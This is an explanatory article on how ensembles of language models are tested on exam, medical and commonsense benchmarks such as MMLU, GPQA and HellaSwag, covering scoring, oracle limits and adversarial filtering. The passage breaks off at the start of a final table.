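# Exam, commonsense and knowledge benchmarks as tests of language model ensembles

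## What language model ensembles are and how a benchmark score compares them

A language model ensemble combines several language models, or several answers sampled from one model, to produce a single answer to each question. The combined models or samples are called its members. The practice comes from older machine learning, where engineers average the predictions of several classifiers in the hope that those that err on different cases will correct one another. Researchers mostly test ensembles on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report how far the ensemble's score exceeds that of a single model.

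### From next-token probabilities to an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which may hold 32,000 entries or more than 150,000 depending on the model. *Merge, Ensemble, and Cooperate!* (Lu, Pang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways to make models work together, writes this as $y_i \sim p(y_i \mid y_{<i})$, meaning that the next token $y_i$ is drawn from a probability distribution that depends on all the tokens before it. The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the step.

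The software commonly chooses each token in one of two ways. It can always take the most probable token, which gives more or less the same answer each time the question is asked. Or it can draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that answers vary from run to run. Ensembles of repeated samples depend on that variation.

### Three points at which to combine models

*Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) sorts ensembles by whether they combine models before, during or after inference, which is when a model works on a question.

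Ensembles that combine models before inference use a router, which reads the question and chooses one model to answer it. Only that model runs, so the method uses little compute. Routers usually learn from records of which models did well on which past questions. A router must choose before any model has answered, and the question alone may not show which model will do best. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared ten methods over 21 datasets and 33 models, and found that most performed about equally well and that several, including commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

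During inference, the members write one answer together. The commonest form is the token-level ensemble. At each step every member computes its probabilities for the next token, the system averages them, and all members continue from the token that comes out on top. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble*, give the general formula, which in simplified notation is

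$$p_{\text{ens}} = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + \dots + w_n p_n,$$

with weights $w$ that add up to one. Suppose two models are completing "The capital of Australia is". The first gives Sydney 0.50 and Canberra 0.45; the second gives Sydney 0.15 and Canberra 0.80. With equal weights the averages are 0.325 and 0.625, and the ensemble writes Canberra. A vote between the two models would have tied, since a vote ignores the size of the probabilities. Yu, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Ceiling of the LLM Community*, see a further advantage in combining this early: it can stop a wrong first token from dragging the rest of the answer after it.

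The formula assumes that all members share a vocabulary, but they usually don't. *Determine-Then-Ensemble* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the name "James", which may be a single token in one model but two tokens, "Jam" and "es", in another. The second model then has no probability for the token "James" to average with the first model's. Much of the research on token-level ensembles is about ways around this problem. Yu and colleagues merge the vocabularies into one large list. Yao and colleagues align only the ten or so most probable tokens from each model. DeePEn, a method from *Ensemble Learning for Heterogeneous Large Language Models with Deep Parallel Collaboration* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2024), describes every token by its similarity to the tokens that all members share, averages in that common space, and then searches for the matching probabilities in the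 vocabulary of one main model. Other methods in this family combine spans of a few words, or whole steps of reasoning, instead of single tokens.

Methods that combine models after inference work with complete answers. A majority vote takes the most common answer, even if no more than half of the members give it (strictly a plurality). Some methods use a ranking model to select one answer, and some pass the best few to another model that merges them into a new text. A cascade runs the models in order, generally from small to large, and stops once an answer looks reliable enough. In a debate, models read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote. Chen and colleagues classify debate as collaboration, a related category, whereas *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (2025) includes it among the ensembles it compares. The classification hardly affects how a test is scored,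 because a debate also produces one answer per question from several models.

The families differ a good deal in how much computation they need. Lu and colleagues point out that a router adds little to the computation of running one model, that a token-level ensemble of $k$ members runs all $k$ models at every step, and that methods that combine complete answers need $k$ full runs plus the time to select or merge.

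### Different models, or one model several times

An ensemble need not contain different models. In self-consistency, the system randomly samples several answers to the same question from one model and takes the most common answer. The surveys disagree on whether this counts as an ensemble. Lu and colleagues call it "self-ensemble" and exclude it, while Chen and colleagues include repeated queries to one model among the after-inference methods.

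Sampling one model repeatedly and combining different models can correct different errors. If a model answers a two-option question correctly in 60% of its samples, the majority of five independent samples is correct about 68% of the time. If it is correct in only 40% of its samples, the majority is correct about 32% of the time, which is worse than using a single sample. Repeated sampling therefore reduces occasional mistakes but makes the mistakes a model usually makes more likely. Adding a different model can help with these, provided it does not usually make the same mistakes.

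### Accuracy, chance level and the form of the answer

Accuracy is the share of questions that a system answers correctly. It means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy expected from random guessing. The chance level is $1/K$ on a test with $K$ options per question, and practically zero where the model must write the answer itself. Yi-6B, one of the models in the DeePEn experiments, scored 76.15% on PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical common sense, and 63.25% on MMLU, a four-option test of exam questions in 57 subjects. The PIQA score is higher, but it is 26 points above chance, while the MMLU score is 38 points above. In one version of their method, Huang and colleagues account for this by weighting each member of the ensemble in proportion to its accuracy minus the chance level.

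A scorer can mark a multiple-choice answer by checking which option the model assigns the highest probability, but it compares a written answer with a list of accepted ones. Written answers are also harder to combine. Yao and colleagues asked two models who wrote the lyrics of "He Ain't Heavy, He's My Brother". LLaMA3 gave only the correct name, Bob Russell, while Qwen2 gave a wrong name followed by several sentences about the song. The ranking model chose Qwen2's answer, and in a sample of knowledge questions it chose the longer response about 70% to 80% of the time.

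Many tests use few-shot prompting, which places a few solved examples before the question to show the model the task and the expected form of answer. "Five-shot" means five examples, and "zero-shot" means none.

### How a standard suite took hold

Huang and colleagues tested DeePEn on six benchmarks under three labels, an early case of a selection that later ensemble papers took over.

| Label | Benchmark | Questions | Answer | Solved examples |
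|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examination | MMLU | 57 school, university and professional subjects | Multiple choice | 5 |
| Examination | ARC-Challenge | School science tests | Multiple choice | 0 |
| Reasoning | GSM8K | School mathematics problems | Written (a number) | 4 |
| Reasoning | PIQA | Everyday physical common sense | Multiple choice | 0 |
| Knowledge | TriviaQA | Trivia | Written | 5 |
| Knowledge | Natural Questions | Queries from Google search | Written | 5 |

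They ran the tests with scripts from OpenCompass, an open-source evaluation platform. EvalScope's *OpenCompass* documentation lists the same six datasets under the same three headings, so the labels probably came with the scripts. Yao and colleagues then used all six with the same labels and numbers of solved examples. A year later, Zeng and colleagues kept five and replaced ARC with a summarization test. *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026) still used MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, though other researchers had by then moved to harder tests of the same form.

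These labels are unreliable. OpenCompass' more recent list of *dataset statistics* puts GSM8K under mathematics. RouterBench, a collection for testing routers, classes ARC as commonsense reasoning and MMLU as knowledge, according to *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026). *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) says it uses MMLU because the test requires both broad knowledge and strong reasoning. A claim that an ensemble "improves reasoning" may therefore rest on GSM8K and PIQA, or on very different tests.

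The suite has lasted partly because its answers are short, a program can mark them, and a vote usually only has to count matching letters or numbers. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) measured 67 models on tests of this general kind, nearly all marked automatically, and puts the cost of all the reported experiments at about $270. Huang and colleagues could hold a plain vote on the multiple-choice tests and GSM8K, but for TriviaQA and Natural Questions they had to select the answer whose wording was most similar to the others. Long answers are harder still to combine. Yun, Ki and colleagues report in *When to Ensemble* that token-level averaging succeeds on short answers, but that averaging at every token often makes long texts worse.

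### A ten-question example

Three models, X, Y and Z, take a ten-question test with options A to D, and the ensemble is their majority vote.

| Question | Correct | X | Y | Z | Vote | Vote compared with X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B | D | B | both right |
| 2 | D | D | D | A | D | both right |
| 3 | A | A | A | A | A | both right |
| 4 | C | C | C | C | C | both right |
| 5 | C | C | A | C | C | both right |
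| 6 | A | A | B | A | A | both right |
| 7 | B | B | D | D | D | damaged |
| 8 | D | A | D | D | D | rescued |
| 9 | C | B | C | C | C | rescued |
| 10 | A | C | C | B | C | both wrong |

X gets seven questions right, and Y and Z get six each. X is the best member, meaning the model in the ensemble with the highest accuracy on this test. The vote gets eight right. The gain is the ensemble's accuracy minus that of a stated comparison, normally the best member. Here it is 80% minus 70%, or 10 percentage points.

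Ten points on ten questions is one question, but three answers changed. Questions 8 and 9 are rescued, meaning that the comparison model gets them wrong and the ensemble gets them right. Question 7 is damaged: X had it right, and Y and Z outvoted it with the same wrong answer. In general

$$\text{gain} = 100 \times \frac{\text{rescued} - \text{damaged}}{\text{number of questions}}.$$

Rescuing one question and damaging none would have given the same 10 points, as would rescuing three and damaging two, so the score alone does not distinguish these cases. Scoring also needs a rule for ties when the number of members or of distinct answers allows them. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (Ali, 2026) gives partial credit, so a two-way tie that includes the correct answer counts as half a question.

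Damage can cancel the whole gain. *From Small to Large* (2026) compared twelve models on medical reasoning. The vote of all twelve scored 88.0% and the best single model 88.3%, a difference too small to distinguish the two. The paper's explanation is that several weaker models can outvote a strong one that disagrees with them, as happened in question 7.

Ali also uses the words "rescue" and "damage", but to compare two members' answers, regardless of the ensemble's final answer. Comparing X with Y in this way gives two rescue questions (8 and 9, where only Y is right) and three damage questions (5, 6 and 7, where only X is right). The vote got only one of those three wrong, because Z was also right on the other two. In Ali's count, $d = r + \Delta$, where $d$ and $r$ are the shares of damage and rescue questions and $\Delta$ is the stronger model's lead in accuracy. Here that is 30% = 20%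 + 10%. When one model is weaker, there are always more damage questions than rescue questions, so a gain over the stronger model requires a combining rule that picks the right answer on most of these questions.

Oracle accuracy is the share of questions that at least one member answers correctly. In the table it is 90%, because question 10 is the only one that all three models get wrong. A perfect router would reach this accuracy, and, as Josef Chen stresses, no system that always outputs one of its members' answers can exceed it. In Chen's study, the best of 15 models scored 85.0% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and the oracle accuracy was 97.0%, so a router, vote or cascade could gain at most 12 points. This limit doesn't apply to token-level averaging or merging, which can produce an answer that no member gave on its own.

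## Subject examinations: MMLU, ARC, GPQA and their successors

How much an ensemble can gain depends partly on how hard the test is for its members. If they already answer nearly everything correctly, few errors remain for the ensemble to correct. The examination benchmarks range from science questions for eight-year-olds to questions that few specialists can answer, and researchers have built harder ones as the older ones became too easy for models.

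### Examinations written for people

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Random guessing would score about 25%. Some subjects come at more than one level, such as high school and professional psychology. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the GRE, a US test for admission to graduate school, and for the US medical licensing examination. The paper gives 14,079 test questions, but the released test set that researchers normally use has 14,042. Each subject has at least 100 test questions, plus five more that serve as solved examples.

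Crowd workers with no special training scored 34.5% on MMLU. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at 89.8%, using the 95th-percentile score on the real examinations behind the questions and guessing where they had no such figure. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading models were scoring above 90% by early 2025.

The human scores in *AGIEval* (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2023) have a firmer basis, because its questions come from official examinations that many people sit. The benchmark has 8,062 questions from the Chinese and American college entrance examinations, the US law school admission test, Chinese examinations for lawyers and civil servants, and mathematics competitions. *AGIEval* puts average test-takers at 67% and top test-takers (mostly the best 1%) at 91%, largely by rescaling published examination results. About 1,100 of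 the questions require a written answer and the rest are multiple choice, so no single chance level applies. More than half are in Chinese, so an ensemble that pairs a model strong in Chinese with one strong in English may gain largely from covering both languages rather than from better knowledge of the subjects.

### Questions that programs got wrong

ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (no relation to the ARC-AGI puzzles), contains school science questions for pupils aged about 8 to 13. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, collected 7,787 of them and ran two simple programs on the whole set. A search program looked through 50 billion tokens of web text for a sentence that matched the question together with one of the options. A word-association program measured how strongly the words of the question go with the words of each option, using a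 measure called pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI} = \log \frac{\text{observed rate}}{\text{expected rate}}.$$

The observed rate is how often two words appear within ten words of each other in the web text, and the expected rate is how often they would if they were unrelated. Both programs can answer that a barometer measures pressure, because many web sentences mention the two together. ARC-Challenge consists of the 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong, of which 1,172 form the test set. One of them asks which property of a mineral a person can determine just by looking at it: hardness, luster, mass or weight. No sentence in the web text gave the answer (luster) in the question's words, and "mineral" occurs more often near "hardness" than near "luster".

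The questions are a challenge for two programs from 2018. In Yun and colleagues' experiments, InternLM3-8B, a small model with about 8 billion parameters, scored 90.27%.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, filtered MMLU in a similar way, but with language models. They ran eight small models, including Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, and removed every question that more than four of them got right, which was 5,886 questions, or 42%. They then added problems from a website of science and engineering exercises and from two collections of university-level problems, generated extra wrong options with GPT-4-Turbo, and had experts check the result. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Most have ten options and the average is 9.47, so random guessing would get about 11% right.

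*SuperGPQA* (2025), the largest of these tests, has 26,529 graduate-level questions in 285 subfields, with an average of 9.67 options each. Experts chose the textbooks and other sources, students turned the problems into multiple-choice questions, and models helped to find questions that were faulty or too easy. When several models chose the same wrong option, the team treated the question as suspect and sent it to an expert. The team found that these shared errors often came from wrong solutions on exercise websites, which the models had apparently memorized. A majority vote cannot correct these errors, because the ensemble's members agree on them.

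Filtering can also put particular ensembles at a disadvantage. MMLU-Pro includes an MMLU question only if at most four of the eight filter models answered it correctly, so at most half of their votes could have gone to the right answer on these questions in their original four-option form. Yi-6B, one of the eight, was also used in the DeePEn experiments. The MMLU-Pro score of an ensemble built from the filter models or their close relatives may understate how well it would do on unfiltered questions.

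### Questions that experts wrote to be hard

GPQA is short for "Google-proof Q&A". *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) describes it as a set of 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. Skilled and motivated non-experts scored 34%, nine points above chance on questions with four options. Most researchers use the Diamond set, which has 198 questions that expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Each of these questions is worth about half a percentage point, so a small gain may reflect only a few questions.

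Nearly 1,000 specialists from 50 countries contributed questions to Humanity's Last Exam. The organizers tried each question on several leading models and rejected those the models could answer. About 70,000 attempts yielded 13,000 questions that the models failed, and reviewers with graduate degrees reduced these to 2,500. Of these, 24% are multiple choice with five or more options, and the rest need a short written answer, so guessing would score less than 5% overall. About 14% include an image, and Phan and colleagues used only the text questions to test models that cannot read images. Researchers who test an ensemble containing such a model have to state which subset they used.

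One sample question is how many pairs of tendons a small oval bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The answer is a single number, but the fact is obscure and there are no options to choose from.

The first published scores ranged from 2.7% to 13.4%. Phan and colleagues say these were low partly by design, and attribute some of the correct answers to chance variation between runs. An ensemble of the models used to filter the questions would have had few correct answers to combine, because the organizers had removed nearly every question those models could reliably answer.

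### Which tests still separate strong systems

| Test | Questions | Options | Chance level | Human score | High score (date) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | Usually 4 | About 25% | – | 90.3%, by an 8B model |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 4 | 25% | 34.5% crowd workers; 89.8% experts (estimate) | Over 90% (early 2025) |
| AGIEval | 8,062 | Varies; some written | Varies | 67% average; 91% top | 61.3% (2023) |
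| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 9.47 on average | About 11% | – | 85.0% (2026) |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 4 | 25% | 34% skilled non-experts (all 448 questions) | 94.0% (2026) |
| SuperGPQA | 26,529 | 9.67 on average | Just over 10% | – | 61.8% (early 2025) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 24% with 5 or more; the rest written | Under 5% | – | About 38% (February 2026) |

The best systems in late 2026 score at least as high as the last column shows, because stronger models have come out since those results. The AGIEval and SuperGPQA scores come from models several generations old.

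ARC-Challenge and MMLU no longer distinguish strong systems from one another. This was visible by 2024, when GPT-4o led GPT-4-Turbo by about one point on MMLU but by nine on MMLU-Pro. Wang and colleagues also found that MMLU-Pro scores depended less on the wording of the prompt, typically varying by about 2 points across 24 reasonable wordings, compared with 4 to 5 on MMLU. Some of MMLU's answer keys are wrong, so a system that answered every question correctly would score below 100%.

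GPQA Diamond leaves little room for an ensemble to improve on the best single model. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 21 models ten times each, and the best averaged 94.0%, or about 12 wrong answers out of 198. They estimate that always picking the model most likely to be right on each question would give 99.0%, a gain of five points, or about ten questions. They present this as an 82.7% reduction in errors, which makes it look bigger. Most of the team work at Martian, a company that builds model routers and so has an interest in large gains from routing. Newer models have since overtaken the ones they tested, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the possible gain is probably smaller now.

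MMLU-Pro left more room for improvement. The best of Josef Chen's 15 models scored 12 points below the oracle accuracy. Humanity's Last Exam left the most room in February 2026, when the leading model on its public leaderboard scored about 38%, according to *Watson & Holmes* (2026). Humanity's Last Exam and SuperGPQA are the most likely of these tests to separate strong systems, but these scores are old, so a tester should run the ensemble's best member alone before relying on either test.

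A benchmark's usefulness for testing an ensemble depends on how well the member models score on it. In Yun and colleagues' experiments, two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 68.86% and 67.52% of a set of MMLU questions correctly, so MMLU can still show whether an ensemble of such models works.

### Recall and reasoning

A model may get an examination question wrong because it lacks a fact or because it reasons incorrectly. In MMLU, global facts, anatomy and marketing mostly require recall, while elementary mathematics and formal logic mostly require reasoning. Many questions in professional medicine and law require both. One medical question describes a man with low blood calcium after surgeons removed his thyroid and tied off several vessels in his neck, and asks which damaged vessel explains it. The model has to infer that the glands regulating calcium have lost their blood supply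 and remember which artery feeds them.

GPT-3, the strongest model of its family in 2020, was much better at recall than at calculation. On MMLU, it scored 69% in US foreign policy and 26% in college chemistry, and nine of its ten weakest subjects relied heavily on mathematics or calculation. It could state the order of arithmetic operations but calculated (1 + 1) × 2 as 3.

Comparing scores with and without written reasoning gives a rough idea of the mix. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its working before it answers. Wang and colleagues measured the difference this makes:

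| Model | MMLU, direct | MMLU, with reasoning | MMLU-Pro, direct | MMLU-Pro, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2% | 88.7% | 53.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 86.7% | 86.5% | 48.4% | 63.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.6% | 62.7% | 31.5% | 35.4% |

Reasoning made little difference on MMLU and lowered Llama-3-8B's score, but it raised GPT-4o's score on MMLU-Pro by 19 points. MMLU-Pro is still far from a pure reasoning test. Experts who examined 120 of GPT-4o's errors on it attributed 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing specialist knowledge and 12% to miscalculation.

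Results within AGIEval vary just as much. Written reasoning raised GPT-4's score from 64.6% to 95.0% on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance test, but lowered it from 53.3% to 44.7% on the Chinese-language part of China's college entrance test. In SuperGPQA, 42% of all questions need calculation, but the share is 66% in science, 3% in medicine and under 1% in law. GPQA has no such count, but non-experts struggle with its questions even with good resources, which suggests that looking up one fact is seldom enough. Humanity's Last Exam emphasizes difficult mathematics but also includes questions of pure specialist knowledge, like the one on hummingbirds.

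The mix of subjects matters because repeated sampling corrects only occasional slips, such as calculation errors, and a model that lacks a fact needs another model to supply it. Repeated sampling should therefore help most in mathematics and physics, while combining different models should help more in history or law. Few papers report the scores by subject needed to check this.

### Which ensembles use which test

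Researchers who combine models token by token mostly use MMLU and ARC-Challenge. Huang and colleagues and Yao and colleagues used both, and Yun and colleagues used ARC-Challenge with MMLU-Redux, a set of MMLU questions whose answers experts have rechecked. One reason is that when the answer is a single letter, the models have to agree on only one token. The method also needs each model's full probabilities, so researchers run it on open-weight models (which anyone can download), usually small ones that still get many MMLU questions wrong.

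An ensemble's gain on single-letter answers may disappear when the ensemble's models write out their reasoning. Yun and colleagues tested UniTE, a method from Yao and colleagues, in both formats.

| System | MMLU-Redux, direct | MMLU-Redux, with reasoning | ARC-Challenge, direct | ARC-Challenge, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.86% | 74.88% | 87.37% | 88.74% |
| InternLM3-8B | 67.52% | 76.89% | 88.57% | 90.27% |
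| UniTE, combining both | 69.36% | 73.39% | 88.40% | 87.97% |

On MMLU-Redux, UniTE scored 0.50 points above the best member when the models answered directly, but 3.50 points below it when they wrote out their reasoning. Yun and colleagues trace the loss to the mismatch between the models' vocabularies. The ensemble may pick a fragment of a word that one member would never produce alone, which disrupts that member's next prediction, and these errors build up over a long text. Averaging only at suitable points turned the loss into a gain of 1.03 points. A more basic objection to the direct-answer result is that the ensemble's 69.36% is lower than either member's score alone with written reasoning.

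Work on repeated sampling and reasoning has mostly moved to MMLU-Pro and GPQA, where reasoning helps more and stronger models have had more room to improve. Josef Chen used MMLU-Pro, and Fowler and colleagues used GPQA Diamond. Ali collected 767,520 answers from ten open-weight models on GPQA Diamond and a sample of SuperGPQA. Exceptions include *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, which uses MMLU to study how to choose ensemble members.

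Results on one subject examination do not always carry over to another. Ali fitted a formula on SuperGPQA to predict how much a pair of models would gain from a weighted vote. The predicted and actual gains had a rank correlation of 0.84 on SuperGPQA but only 0.51 on GPQA Diamond. Diamond's small size may partly explain the difference.

### What an average over subjects hides

Llama-2-70B scored 37.5% on MMLU-Pro in Wang and colleagues' tests, and InternMath-20B-Plus, a model trained for mathematics, scored 37.1%. Despite these similar averages, InternMath led by 56.1% to 26.8% in mathematics, and Llama led by 45.9% to 20.5% in history.

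If a router sends the mathematics questions to InternMath and everything else to Llama, it gains 29.3 points in mathematics over Llama alone. Mathematics makes up 1,351 of the 12,032 questions, so the overall gain is 3.3 points. The overall score doesn't show that all of the gain came from one subject, or that the router did no better than Llama in the other thirteen. A large gain in one subject can also disappear from the average if the ensemble gets as many more questions wrong in other subjects.

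The averaging method also affects the result. Some researchers count every question equally, which gives large subjects more weight, and others average the subject scores, so two papers could report different gains from identical answers. On MMLU, 20 additional correct answers in a subject of 100 questions raise the score by 0.14 points if all questions count equally, but by 0.35 points if all 57 subjects count equally.

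Stronger models also lead in different subjects, though by smaller margins. Fowler and colleagues cite a comparison of GPT-4-base with Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model, on MMLU's medical subjects. GPT-4-base scored higher in medical genetics (97.0% to 92.0%), and Med-PaLM 2 scored higher in college medicine (83.2% to 80.9%). The usual argument for ensembles in medicine is based on differences like these.

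### Medical examinations

*Large Language Model Synergy for Ensemble Learning in Medical Question Answering* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a system called LLM-Synergy on three medical benchmarks. The MedMCQA test set has 4,183 four-option questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. The MedQA test set has 1,272 five-option questions in the style of the US licensing examination. In PubMedQA, the model answers a research question with yes, no or maybe. The study used a PubMedQA test set of 11,269 questions, but experts have reviewed only 1,000 in the whole collection, so they cannot have supplied most of the test answers.

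Yang and colleagues used two methods to combine four models of about 13 billion parameters, two of them trained on medical text. The weighted vote gives each model one fixed weight per benchmark, learned from training questions. The grouped vote first sorts the questions into 5 to 12 groups with similar content, then learns separate weights for each group.

| Benchmark | Chance level | MedAlpaca-13B | Llama2-13B | Vicuna-13B | MedLlama-13B | Weighted vote | Grouped vote |
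|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 25% | 27.97% | 32.03% | 26.13% | 31.03% | 35.84% | 38.01% |
| PubMedQA | 33% | 95.27% | 93.09% | 93.15% | 86.11% | 96.21% | 96.36% |
| MedQA | 20% | 37.26% | 24.61% | 24.14% | 23.58% | 37.26% | 38.13% |

The weighted vote beat the best member by 3.81 points on MedMCQA. On PubMedQA it gained 0.94 points according to the scores and the paper's discussion, though the abstract gives 0.64. On MedQA it tied with MedAlpaca, which was far ahead of the other members. MedAlpaca's weight was probably so large that the vote repeated its answers. The grouped vote did better on all three datasets, beating the best member by 5.98 points on MedMCQA, 1.09 on PubMedQA and 0.87 on MedQA.

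The rule for adjusting the weights is an odd choice for these tests. Yang and colleagues use

$$\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2} \ln \frac{1 - E}{E},$$

where $E$ is the share of questions a model gets wrong. The formula suits problems with two options, where a model with more than 50% errors is worse than a coin toss. With four options, Llama2-13B's 68% errors on MedMCQA are better than chance, yet they give an adjustment of −0.38.

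The members were also very weak. On MedMCQA the best of them scored 7 points above chance, and on MedQA three of the four were within 5 points of chance. In a preliminary test on 200 questions from each benchmark, GPT-4 alone scored 71% on MedMCQA and 66.5% on MedQA, about 33 and 28 points more than the better ensemble scored in the main test. On PubMedQA it scored 59%, less than the small models. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is far behind the models of late 2026.

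The preliminary figures may be unreliable, because MedAlpaca scored 70% on MedQA in that test and 37.26% in the main one, a difference much too large to be due to chance. At most, the study shows that voting helps models with little medical knowledge. With the much stronger models in *From Small to Large*, a vote of twelve brought no improvement.

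## Commonsense tests: PIQA, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and CommonsenseQA

Almost any adult can answer the questions in commonsense tests, which were designed to be hard only for computers. Crowd workers score about 95% on PIQA and HellaSwag, but they did poorly on MMLU, which, like other subject examinations, tests knowledge that most people lack.

In this research, commonsense reasoning means using general knowledge about objects and people to judge what is likely or sensible in an everyday situation. Much of that knowledge is too obvious to write down, so a model that learns only from text may never have read it. *PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) gives the example that a toothpick is a bad tool for applying eyeshadow.

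### How each test turns common sense into a choice

Each PIQA question gives a goal and two solutions, one that works and a similar one that fails. In one question, the goal is to make an outdoor pillow, and the solutions are to blow into either a tin can or a trash bag and tie it with a rubber band. Crowd workers wrote the questions using ideas from a website of do-it-yourself projects. In about 60% of the questions, the two solutions differ by only one or two words.

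Each HellaSwag question gives the start of a scene and four possible continuations. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) prints an example in which a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is running around to avoid a bath. In the four endings, she rinses the bucket with soap and blow-dries the dog's head, uses a hose to keep the dog from getting soapy, gets the dog wet before it runs off again, or climbs into the bathtub with the dog. The third is correct. Correct endings come from video captions and from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles, and a language model wrote the wrong ones.

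WinoGrande builds on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 expert-written puzzles about which noun a pronoun refers to. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) replaced the pronoun with a blank and had crowd workers write sentences in pairs. In one pair, Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, so one of them had less time to get ready for school. Changing "less" to "more" changes the answer from Robert to Samuel. A model whose answer doesn't depend on this word gets exactly one of the two right.

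*CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) has five-option questions built from ConceptNet, a graph that links everyday concepts by relations such as "is located at". Workers saw one concept, such as a river, with three others that have the same relation to it: waterfall, bridge and valley. For each of the three, they wrote a question to which only that concept was the right answer. For "bridge", the question was where to stand on a river to see falling water without getting wet. Each question also has two more wrong options, one from the graph and one that the worker made up.

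Social IQa, from *SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019), has three-option questions about motives and feelings. In one example, Alex has spilled food all over the floor, and the options for what Alex will want to do next are to taste it, mop up or run around in the mess. Some wrong options are correct answers to a different question about the same event, such as what happened before it, which makes them similar in style to the right answer.

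### Adversarial filtering

People who write wrong answers tend to leave traces in them, such as negations, and a model can learn to spot the traces without understanding the question. Adversarial filtering uses models to find and remove questions with such clues. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, proceeded as follows:

1. GPT, OpenAI's language model from 2018, wrote many candidate endings for each scene.
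2. The researchers split the scenes at random and trained BERT-Large, a Google model, on 80% of them to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. On the other 20%, they replaced the machine-written endings that BERT recognized easily with other candidates.
4. They repeated the last two steps with new splits and a fresh copy of BERT until its accuracy stopped falling.
5. Crowd workers looked at each real ending next to five machine-written ones, and the researchers replaced any of the five that seemed realistic. They kept the 70,000 scenes on which workers were most likely to pick the real ending.

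The human check was essential because, before it, the video captions were hard for people as well as for BERT. BERT scored 25.5%, about chance level, and people scored only 60%. After the check, people scored 94%.

Sakaguchi and colleagues developed a cheaper version, AFLite, which deletes whole questions instead of rewriting answers. Workers had written 77,000 questions, and 53,000 of them passed a check by three other workers. The researchers trained RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on 6,000 of these and set them aside. They then used RoBERTa to turn each of the other 47,000 into a list of numbers. In each round, 64 simple classifiers learned from random samples of 10,000 questions and predicted the answers to the rest. Every question then received a score:

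$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{correct predictions for the question}}{\text{all predictions for the question}}.$$

In each round, AFLite deleted the 500 highest-scoring questions among those that scored at least 0.75, and it stopped when fewer than 500 reached that score. This left 12,282 questions. One deleted question was about a monkey that loved the balls but ignored the blocks because it found "them" exciting. "Loved" and "exciting" are both positive words, which is enough to link "them" to the balls. The sentence about Robert and Samuel has no such clue.

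The procedure often deleted only one sentence of a pair. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that about a third of the remaining questions have no partner, but *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the share at slightly more than half. It also argues that many of the remaining sentences don't meet the original criteria for a Winograd puzzle.

PIQA went through AFLite with BERT, and Social IQa through a light filter of the same kind. CommonsenseQA is hard mainly because its wrong options are closely related to the right one. When Talmor and colleagues replaced them with random concepts, BERT-Large's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 92.3%.

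### Why the difficulty did not last

A filter removes what is easy for one model, but a later model may use other clues or have more knowledge. This had happened to SWAG, the predecessor of HellaSwag. The best models scored under 60% on SWAG when it appeared in 2018, but BERT soon reached 86%. BERT still scored 74.8% when Zellers and colleagues showed it only the endings, without the scene, because it could recognize the style of the older, weaker model that had written the wrong endings. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018) had raised the same concern about mixing human-written and machine-written endings.

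Filtering questions with one model can make them harder for that model than for others. BERT usually outperformed GPT at the time, but on PIQA, where BERT had served as the filter, it scored 66.8% and GPT scored 69.2%. Zellers and colleagues built a trial version of HellaSwag's WikiHow questions with BERT-Base as the filter. BERT-Large, which is about three times the size, scored 63% on it.

Zellers and colleagues (2019) estimated that reaching human accuracy on HellaSwag would take a billion GPU-hours of training, or more than 100,000 years on one graphics card, unless algorithms or hardware improved. Both have since improved, and *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports 95.5%, level with the human score. On PIQA, *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) reports 86.4% for Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open-weight model, so stronger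 models probably score higher.

| Test | Options | Chance level | Validation questions | Human score | Best model at release | Recent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
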